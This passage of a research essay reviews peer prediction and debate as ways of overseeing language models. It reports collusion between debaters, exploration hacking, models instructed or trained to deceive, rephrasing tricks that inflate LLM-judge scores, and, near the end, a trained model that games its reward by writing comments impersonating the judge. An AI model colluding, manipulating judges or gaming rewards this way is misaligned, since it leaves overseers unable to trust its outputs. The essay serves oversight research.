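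Two people can be enough to collude in Srinivasan and colleagues' market. The last forecaster gets a flat fee, so that person loses nothing by lying. If the market stands at 10%, and an early forecaster and a partner who turns out to be last both say 99%, the early forecaster earns 2.2 points, whatever the program is like. The random stopping time is a partial defence because nobody knows who will be last, so a coalition would need to hold many of the later places.

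Forecasters who can share their winnings can exploit even a proper scoring rule that uses real outcomes. Suppose one reviewer puts the probability at 44%, another puts it at 4%, and neither can persuade the other. Under the quadratic rule, if both report the average, 24%, they earn 0.08 points more in total whether or not the program is flawed. The supervisor can't see that they disagree but still gets a reasonable average, so this collusion is much less harmful than the other schemes.

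### Why debaters have less to gain

Because debate is zero-sum, Alice and Bob can't raise their combined reward by colluding, even if they take turns winning. If Bob agrees not to challenge Alice's lie, he can still break the deal, expose the lie and win. Payments that reward matching answers lack this property, which is probably the best argument for debate over peer comparison when the agents might collude.

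However, the argument covers only the reward. If both debaters want a flawed program to ship for reasons outside the game, Bob may prefer losing the debate to exposing the flaw. Training should make this less common by reinforcing winning moves, but it can't reinforce moves that Bob never tries. Buhl and colleagues worry about this problem, which is called exploration hacking. Debaters may also want to save effort. If long arguments take a lot of work, both sides would be better off with a short debate that needs little preparation and that each wins half the time, although each could still gain by secretly preparing.

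Using one model for both sides makes such arrangements easier, because each copy can predict what the other will do from what it would do itself, without the negotiation that two different models would need. If the model also counts a win by either copy as its own, the rewards cancel out and it can pursue another goal. Ordinary self-play doesn't require the model to count wins this way, because training still rewards each side's moves separately. Whether a capable model would do so anyway is an open empirical question.

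A zero-sum reward makes the debaters compete to win, which helps the supervisor only if exposing a falsehood is a way to win. If the judge finds a false answer convincing and won't accept any refutation, both debaters do best to give that answer. Each wins half the time, and neither gains by switching to the truth. The supervisor is then no better off than if the debaters had colluded.

### Paying people who can learn from each other

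In experiments, people have found the bad equilibria without talking. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had groups of three or four online workers play a Halloween game for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the players visited a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. Each player privately received a sweet: M&M's with probability 0.2 at one type of house and 0.7 at the other, and gummy bears otherwise. Each then reported a sweet to a clown, who paid the players by comparing their reports. Players saw the payment table and a summary of the others' past reports, but they couldn't communicate.

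In the first version, if everyone always claimed M&M's, each player earned $1.50 a round, the most the game could pay. If everyone had been honest, they would have averaged $0.91. The share of games in which every player always claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% by the end, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

The researchers then made both constant answers pay $1.50, hoping that players wouldn't know which to choose. By the end, players in 36% of games had settled on gummy bears. Players said afterwards that they had coordinated on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets.

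For comparison, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, though they gained nothing by it. The comparison isn't quite fair to peer prediction, since these players also had no one to watch and no payment table to work out. Honesty also took no effort in this game. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic reporting, because a flat fee gives people no reason to make that effort. In those tasks, people are also most tempted to report signals that take little effort to get.

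### Payments designed against collusion

Both of those versions compared each claim with one other player's claim, which always leaves a constant answer that pays more than honesty. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), looked for payments that compare each report with several others. They assume, as in the original method, that the supervisor knows the full signal model. What they can guarantee depends on who colludes:

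| Colluders | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone, all using the same strategy, without sharing money | Honesty can be the only equilibrium in which all use the same strategy |
| Everyone, each with a different strategy | No payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium |
| A small enough group that can't share money | Honesty can be a dominant strategy for its members, if everyone else is honest |
| One person with several fake identities | Honesty can maximize that person's total, if everyone else is honest |

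*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains its main idea with product reviews. Even a good product occasionally disappoints someone, so perfect agreement among buyers is suspicious. The mechanism therefore pays a reviewer the most when their report matches all but one of the others. The exact payments are computed numerically because no simple formula gives them.

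They exclude the case in which one person controls all the identities, because collusion resistance is then clearly impossible. A developer who compares copies of a single model is close to this situation. The last two results in the table require some agents to be honest for other reasons, but copies of one model may all be honest or all be dishonest.

*Trick or Treat* tested two payment rules of this kind, each with four players. One paid a player who claimed M&M's $1.50 if exactly two of the other three did too, but only $0.15 if all three did. If everyone always gave the same answer, each player earned $0.15, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. The other rule removed the equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer, but kept some in which three players always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other.

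The rules removed the reward for collusion and stopped people from settling on a single answer. Under the first rule, fewer than 2% of games reached a constant answer. But no game under either rule ended with all players honest. Under the second rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated for them to see a reason to be honest.

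These experiments came before most of the multi-question mechanisms, and the players met the same partners for many rounds, which the one-round theory doesn't cover. They still seem relevant to AI training, which also repeats the game many times and reinforces whatever has been rewarded. Lehmann notes in his review how quickly the players began to coordinate.

### Paying an agent and training one

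All of these results concern agents who want the payment. Paying a person for honest reports doesn't change that person's goals, but training a model changes the model itself. Friedl and colleagues draw this distinction in their June 2026 paper on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has about things its developers can't observe.

They compare it with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. But the auctioneer has to actually hand over the object. Users of a deployed model expect honest answers without rewarding the model for them, so the developer needs training to produce a model that stays honest when honesty is no longer rewarded.

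The paper's main theorem is that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee this. As in the example of the engineer checking code, a model that predicts the truth and one that predicts the evaluator's judgement can earn the same reward throughout training.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator always rewards its own best guess about the answer, and that the training method does not favor any model over another that does equally well. It also assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, so nobody has to translate the model's concepts, and that each answer is a single best guess instead of a probability. Without shared variables, the problem would presumably be harder.

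The paper's other theorem is about evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. It needs stronger assumptions, including that the model performs optimally under every change in its environment and that its answers don't affect the facts in question.

The paper also shows that if a model is capable enough and has enough evidence to settle a question, its honest answer is the true one. So rewarding true answers does reward honesty on questions the developers can check, but the difficulty is how the model answers the questions they can't.

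I don't think the main theorem implies that training will probably fail, and the word "impossibility" in the title may overstate the result.

The theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how likely each kind of model is. Real training methods may well favour one policy over the other. Developers can also look for evidence in the model's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which study those workings, to provide part of the feedback.

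Peer prediction scores each agent's report against other agents' reports instead of an evaluator's judgment. A model trained this way might learn to report what it observes, or to report whatever other copies of itself would say. If the copies are honest throughout training, both policies earn the same reward. But the second policy can earn more on questions where the copies share a misconception or have a convenient feature to agree on.

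## Peer prediction applied to language models

Qiu and colleagues adapted the source-target-expert mechanism to free text. They tested it on language models, using it both to score answers and to train the model that writes them.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. Another model, the *expert*, predicts what one participant (the target) wrote, with and without seeing what another (the source) wrote. The expert never judges whether an answer is right. As in the three-agent version, the source's score is the change in the log-probability that the expert assigns to the target's answer. If the expert gives that answer a probability of 10% unaided and 20% after reading the source's answer, the source scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the source's answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 5%, the source scores about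 −0.69. Every participant serves as both source and target, and its scores are summed over all pairs and all experts.

A language model can calculate the probability of an answer hundreds of words long, even though that probability is tiny. The researchers first give the expert three other questions with both participants' answers, which show how the target tends to write. They then feed it the target's actual answer and record the probability it gives to each successive piece of text. The answers include the participants' reasoning, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

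The method assumes that someone who solves a tricky problem can often predict where others will go wrong, while someone who gets it wrong can't help the expert much in predicting a correct solution.

### A common prior or a large pool

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share a common prior, honesty by everyone is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. They also state that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward, but their proof of this covers only the participants. The mechanism can also reward experts for accurate predictions, and those rewards would be highest if every participant always gave the same answer. That would matter only if a developer trained the experts too, which the researchers did not do.

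The other theorem drops the common prior. It assumes instead that the priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from one population, and that they don't differ too wildly. Let I₀ be the most that seeing one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's under any prior, and L₀ the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. Honesty is then an equilibrium to within ε, meaning that nobody gains more than ε by lying, with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

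16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + number of possible answers/δ).

A lie designed to exploit one expert's peculiar beliefs should fail on a large and varied pool of experts. This version averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The pool has to be very large. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and nobody gives any of them a probability below 1%, whatever they have seen. I₀ and L₀ are then at most ln 97, or about 4.6 each. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. An honest source can earn at most ln 4, or about 1.4, per comparison on average, so an ε of 0.1 isn't very strict. The proof has ε² in one place where the theorem has ε, which would make the required numbers even larger.

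The main experiments used about four participants and often one expert. The expert was usually a much smaller model and hardly a draw from the same population as the participants. The theorem is therefore a reason to try varied pools, but it doesn't guarantee anything about these experiments.

### Training with a tiny expert

For the training test, the researchers collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law, and rewrote them all to require free-form answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B acted as participants, one of which had instructions to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters.

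They first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they repeated the training with pairs chosen by a judge model that rated each answer. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert worked better than both a judge of the same size and a judge with 7 billion parameters.

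The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to have restored knowledge that the deceptive fine-tuning had suppressed, without adding new knowledge. The test was also fairly favourable to the method, because honest participants outnumbered deceptive ones three to one.

### Detecting deception with a weaker model

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to compare models without training them. Among Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to score higher when the expert had 7 billion parameters.

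One experiment tested whether the scores could expose deception by giving copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and checking how well the scores distinguished the two groups. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Adding participants improved it further, as did adding experts, especially when the smaller experts had more weight.

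The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone doesn't need the informant much, so honest and false testimony earn similar scores. A juror who can't work it out relies on the informant, so false testimony makes the prediction much worse. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately from other effects of using a small model.

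The same trend appeared in a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families. This counts against the alternative explanation that honest answers resemble each other and the expert rewards whatever resembles the majority. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through RLHF, taken from the 2024 study in which students approved more of a trained model's faulty work.

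The trend is less clear in another of their tests, which compares an honest copy of each participant model with a deceptive one. The honest copy should score higher, and random guessing would identify it half the time.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher, average over six participant models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion parameters | 70% | 54–80% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 73% | 67–80% |
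| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 72% | 58–79% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 58% | 44–70% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74% | 66–81% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62% | 53–67% |

The largest Qwen expert did slightly better than the smallest, so smaller experts are not always better. The two 7-billion-parameter experts differed by 12 points, so size is not the only thing that affects how well an expert does.

### Where the scores fail

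A model can be wrong without trying to deceive. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with whether each answer was correct, using three small Qwen models and one Llama model as participants, the correlations were:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge | Consistency-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
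| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. This may be because three of the four participants came from the same model family, so their mistakes may have helped predict each other. A 7-billion-parameter judge produced the best result in the table.

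The researchers attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. This does lower a correlation, but by far too little to explain their figures. If a bell-shaped score perfectly separated the correct half of the answers from the wrong half, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The comparison also cannot turn a positive correlation negative.

Averaging over whole subjects removes much of the noise. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy in a domain was then 0.50, but it varied a great deal:

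| Subject | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less in science and mathematics. The steps in one mathematical argument may also help the expert predict another argument, whereas an isolated fact is little help in predicting what another model will write. A developer who relied on these scores in general knowledge would often have ranked models in the wrong order.

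Whether honest answers score higher also depends on how many participants are honest. With four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. This is another form of the problem of coordinated majorities, although the deceptive participants had only received the same instruction and hadn't planned anything together.

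With a 360-million-parameter expert, the incentive to be honest mostly held. Even with three deceptive participants, one who switched to honesty while the others stayed the same would have scored higher on the whole. But a developer ranking models compares their actual scores from one run, and with three deceptive participants those scores no longer clearly favoured honesty.

Choosing a good expert is therefore important. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers and using the best one. This is sensible, but the chosen expert may not work on questions people can't check. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on about 37,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge of that size to rate one model.

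### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, reduce each answer to a simpler question. One model, the *generator*, answers questions, and several *discriminators* label each answer correct or incorrect. An older method, the consensus game, rewards a generator and a single discriminator for agreeing, so both can profit from accepting a false answer. Peer Elicitation Games pay the discriminators by comparing them with each other, using the determinant score:

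1. The generator answers a batch of eight questions.
2. Each discriminator gives its verdict on every answer.
3. Each pair of discriminators earns the determinant payment for the batch.
4. Each discriminator shifts its probabilities toward verdicts that earn more, and the process repeats.
5. The majority verdict serves as feedback for the generator.

The method changes the probabilities of each model's answers and verdicts directly, without changing the network's weights, so the researchers call it training-free.

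The paper proves a bound on *regret*, which is how much less an agent has earned than it would have with the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight. After T rounds, total regret is at most proportional to √T, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The paper also proves that the discriminators' policies converge to an honest Nash equilibrium.

Both results require the policies to stay near an honest reference policy, in a region where the payments have a convenient shape. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model already fine-tuned to behave honestly, but such a model is much of what a developer would hope to get from the mechanism. The equilibrium they call unique can be unique only within this region, because discriminators who all ignore the answers are also in equilibrium. Low regret means accurate verdicts only if the payments reward accuracy,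 because regret measures lost payments.

The experiments used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each. The figures below are the accuracy of their majority vote on four multiple-choice benchmarks, two of school science (ARC), one of general knowledge (MMLU) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Benchmark | Best discriminator before the game | Best other method | Peer Elicitation Games |
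|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial, even over the best single discriminator. On GPQA, where questions have four options, the method did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing.

It is less clear that honest reporting produced these gains. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest discriminator improved from 57% to 86%, and the other two ended within about a point of it. In the theory, a discriminator has a fixed signal about each answer and earns the most by reporting it. In the experiment, the discriminators changed their verdicts on individual questions until they performed almost identically. This looks more like pooling opinions than getting each model to reveal its own.

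The payment encourages such movement. As in the program example, two agents can earn the maximum by agreeing on a fixed pattern of verdicts, whatever the truth is. The honesty theorem assumes one strategy for all questions, but the experiment adjusted the probabilities separately for each question.

The theorem also assumes that the discriminators' signals are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models run separately, but models that run separately can still have learned the same mistakes. Two of the three discriminators were Qwen models or derived from one, and one of those two was the same model as the generator. In an example from the paper, the generator's answer was that a mouse running from a coyote shows learned behaviour. All three discriminators accepted this at first, and two still did after the game.

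### Paying for written reviews

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" discards most of what a reviewer knows. But estimating how often pairs of reports occur, or asking agents to forecast them, isn't practical for essays. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, therefore went back to the original method, in which the supervisor has to know the signal model, and let a language model supply that knowledge. A reviewer's score is

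ln P(colleague's review | this review),

where P is the language model's estimate. Qiu and colleagues subtract the probability without the source's answer, but that term doesn't depend on what the source writes, so the incentives are the same.

This could reward a reviewer who only paraphrases the abstract, since the colleague's review will probably mention the same topics. A second version therefore gives the language model the abstract as well. Repeating the abstract then no longer improves the prediction of the colleague's review, but mentioning a flaw in a proof that both reviewers found still does. This only partly solves the problem of low-effort signals, because it removes only those that the supervisor thinks to give the model.

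Careful, honest reviewing is an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If the language model's predictions are within ε of the true probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average loss in logarithmic score from using the wrong forecast), a reviewer can't raise their expected score by more than ε by lying or by reading less carefully. Scaling up the payments to compensate for the effort of careful reading also multiplies the possible gain from lying. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy assumption is strong.

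The researchers tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, and on 198,444 restaurant reviews. A second model first rewrote the reviews in a standard format so that a shared writing style wouldn't count as agreement. Scores fell significantly when they replaced a review with one of a different paper or restaurant, or deleted every other sentence. On the conference papers, human reviews scored highest, followed by reviews by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Including the abstract widened the gap between human and model reviews.

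Those models are now very old, so the ranking is weak evidence about reviews by current ones. Because nobody had paid the reviewers under this rule, the test shows that less informative reviews would earn less, but not that reviewers would respond by writing better ones.

### Compared with a model as judge

Asking a strong model to rate each answer is cheaper and more common. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with methods based on mutual information, using reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Every method scores a text by comparing it with a reference text for the same task. The paper tests whether scores match human ratings, fall when a text loses information, and rise when someone rewrites a text to look better without adding information.

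| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings on four datasets | Information-loss tests failed, out of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as judge (four models) | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| Text probabilities | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Comparison of whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Comparison claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agreed best with people but were easy to fool. Rephrasing, or stating every opinion more strongly, often raised the scores they gave. Two of them also preferred fluent answers written from very little information. On medical questions, writing answers this way raised the average score by about one standard deviation.

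The text-probability method uses essentially the same formula as Qiu and colleagues. It did much better than the judges under manipulation, but rephrasing conference reviews raised the scores it gave them. Training a model on that formula is therefore likely to reward presentation to some extent.

The claim-by-claim method splits the reference into claims and asks a model whether the candidate text supports each one. It then does the same with a reference from an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. This scoring rule is close to the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment. Vague praise gains nothing on average because it supports claims about any paper equally well. The formula seems to matter more than the model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge and none when it answered this method's questions.

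Xu and colleagues also show that if a method's expected score is always within ε of the true mutual information, a manipulation that adds no information can raise that score by at most 2ε. The condition has to hold for manipulated texts too, and these may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

A perfect record on manipulation is limited evidence that a method resists it, because a method passes if its score doesn't rise significantly, and a noisy or insensitive score can pass easily. The comparison of whole texts also had no failures on manipulation, yet it missed 15 of the 37 cases in which a text had lost information. The researchers used a fixed list of manipulations, whereas training would push a model toward whatever raises its score. Some of the datasets also had trusted reference texts, which a supervisor wouldn't have for a question whose answer can't be checked.

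A strong judge is probably better than peer comparison for ordinary answers, since its scores track human ratings more closely. Peer comparison seems more useful when a model is learning to exploit the score, or when no available judge is as capable as the model it rates.

### Coherence without incentives

Models can also label their own data by looking for answers that predict each other, with no separate agents to pay. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version *internal coherence maximization*. Given many claims to label true or false, it searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

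α × Σ ln P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of inconsistencies,

where P comes from one pretrained model and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then adds or revises labels one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps the changes that raise the total.

Like the original peer prediction score, the sum rewards giving every claim the same label. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues use simple consistency rules, such as one saying that two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct. Without a consistency rule, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on comparisons of chatbot responses, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions.

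The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources:

| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |

They also had the model guess an author's gender from blog posts, which people got right only about 60% of the time. Using the model's own labels led to 80% accuracy, about the same as using correct labels. In a larger test, they trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built from such labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

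These results are stronger than those for peer prediction, but they concern a different question. The method looks for labels that fit what a pretrained model has already learned, and there is no theorem showing that a model with its own aims would do best by being honest. The method also finds only concepts that are prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, as they had expected.

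*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats debate, internal coherence maximization and related methods as ways of finding the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under a pretrained model. This discourages overfitting, because the pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generated the data. The argument depends on the pretrained model being a good guide to the truth. If most of its training data on a topic repeats a misconception, the most coherent labels may repeat it too.

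## Debate experiments with weaker judges

In most debate experiments, researchers measure how often a weaker judge picks the right answer after reading an argument between two stronger models. They use questions with known answers so they can check the judge's verdicts.

### A hidden text and a one-sided adviser

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about the story, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. The researchers compared this with a judge who had no help, and with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The judges' accuracy was:

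| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Model judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the consultant more persuasive.

Consultancy is a weak baseline here because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the model judge in this study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), however much the consultant knows. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 74% of the time. So debate may beat consultancy only because hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

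Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say that this baseline is probably weak. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tested, but it clearly beat an unaided judge only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate had little or no advantage. Part of Khan and colleagues' gain therefore probably came from the debaters passing on evidence.

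The 2024 study also let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed a consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they accepted right answers slightly less often than with a consultant, but rejected wrong ones much more often.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A *proposer* solves a problem, and a *critic*, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge who can see the problem and the solution decides whether the solution is correct. The experiment used neither hidden texts nor assigned answers. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution in the same way, but without a critic.

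The researchers scored the judge by *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × solutions that rightly got the verdict / (solutions that got it + solutions that deserved it),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

Debate helped three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns of the table, based on a review of transcripts, show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

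| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

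In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This helps training more than rejecting fewer right solutions would, because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them.

In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did alone, and the judge often just summarized the critic's argument. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

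The researchers' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an example of each outcome. One task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program only ruled out sums below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

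In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed at n = 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote out a table of checks, but the table included a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the code. The judge then dismissed the objection.

Both conditions held in every pair that gained and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The judge's checking may also have mattered less than the table suggests. In a June 2026 revision of the post, Elasky and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it should have picked out that it did pick out) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the difference, but the researchers think the judge was probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, even though the critic is a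 copy of the model the judge is meant to supervise.

In the pairs that gained, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. Once the judge had seen a specific objection, more argument rarely changed its verdict. The critic could often name a checkable flaw straight away, so there was less need for later rounds, which in theory help by narrowing a long dispute to one step.

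### How far to trust these gains

The researchers describe their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the baseline improved. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, and the study measured verdicts but did not train any model on them.

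The revised post added mathematics, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. But a judge who saw only the solution, with no speeches at all, matched or beat full debate for two of the three:

| Debater and judge, mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

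For gpt-oss, the proposer's speeches made the judge perform worse, and the critic's speeches only reversed that decline. The three original gains are better supported, because in those cases the judge scored 15 to 19 points higher after seeing the debate than after seeing only the solution.

In the comments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often, even if they are guessing. The team calculated that this could explain only about one point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain on code. The three original gains were still substantial in plain accuracy, at 7.6 to 10.9 points.

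The commenter also said that the method was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to a debate, because the critic was free to agree. This seems fair. A critic that gains nothing by winning has less reason to mislead the judge than Bob has in a zero-sum game. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, mainly because judges endorsed plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

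### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose between two claims before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

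People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, whereas with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But guessing after the debate would have given 50% accuracy, so about half of the gain could come from people giving up a mistaken belief without learning the truth. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Using several judges did not help when the judges were models, but a weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

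*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that model judges gained more accuracy from a consultant who was right than from a debate, but lost a lot when the consultant was wrong. Debate was therefore safer, especially for the weaker judge.

### Debate as a training reward

A judge's accuracy may change as debaters learn to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this by training debaters against copies of themselves, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants produced no such gain.

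*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative training experiment so far. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge provides the reward. Alice, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged her answers. In the debate version, the same model that played Alice also played Bob, who criticized each solution. Alice's reward was r, the share of eight sampled verdicts that favoured her, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

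| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was small. The critic's more important effect was to keep Alice's accuracy near its peak as training continued, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training.

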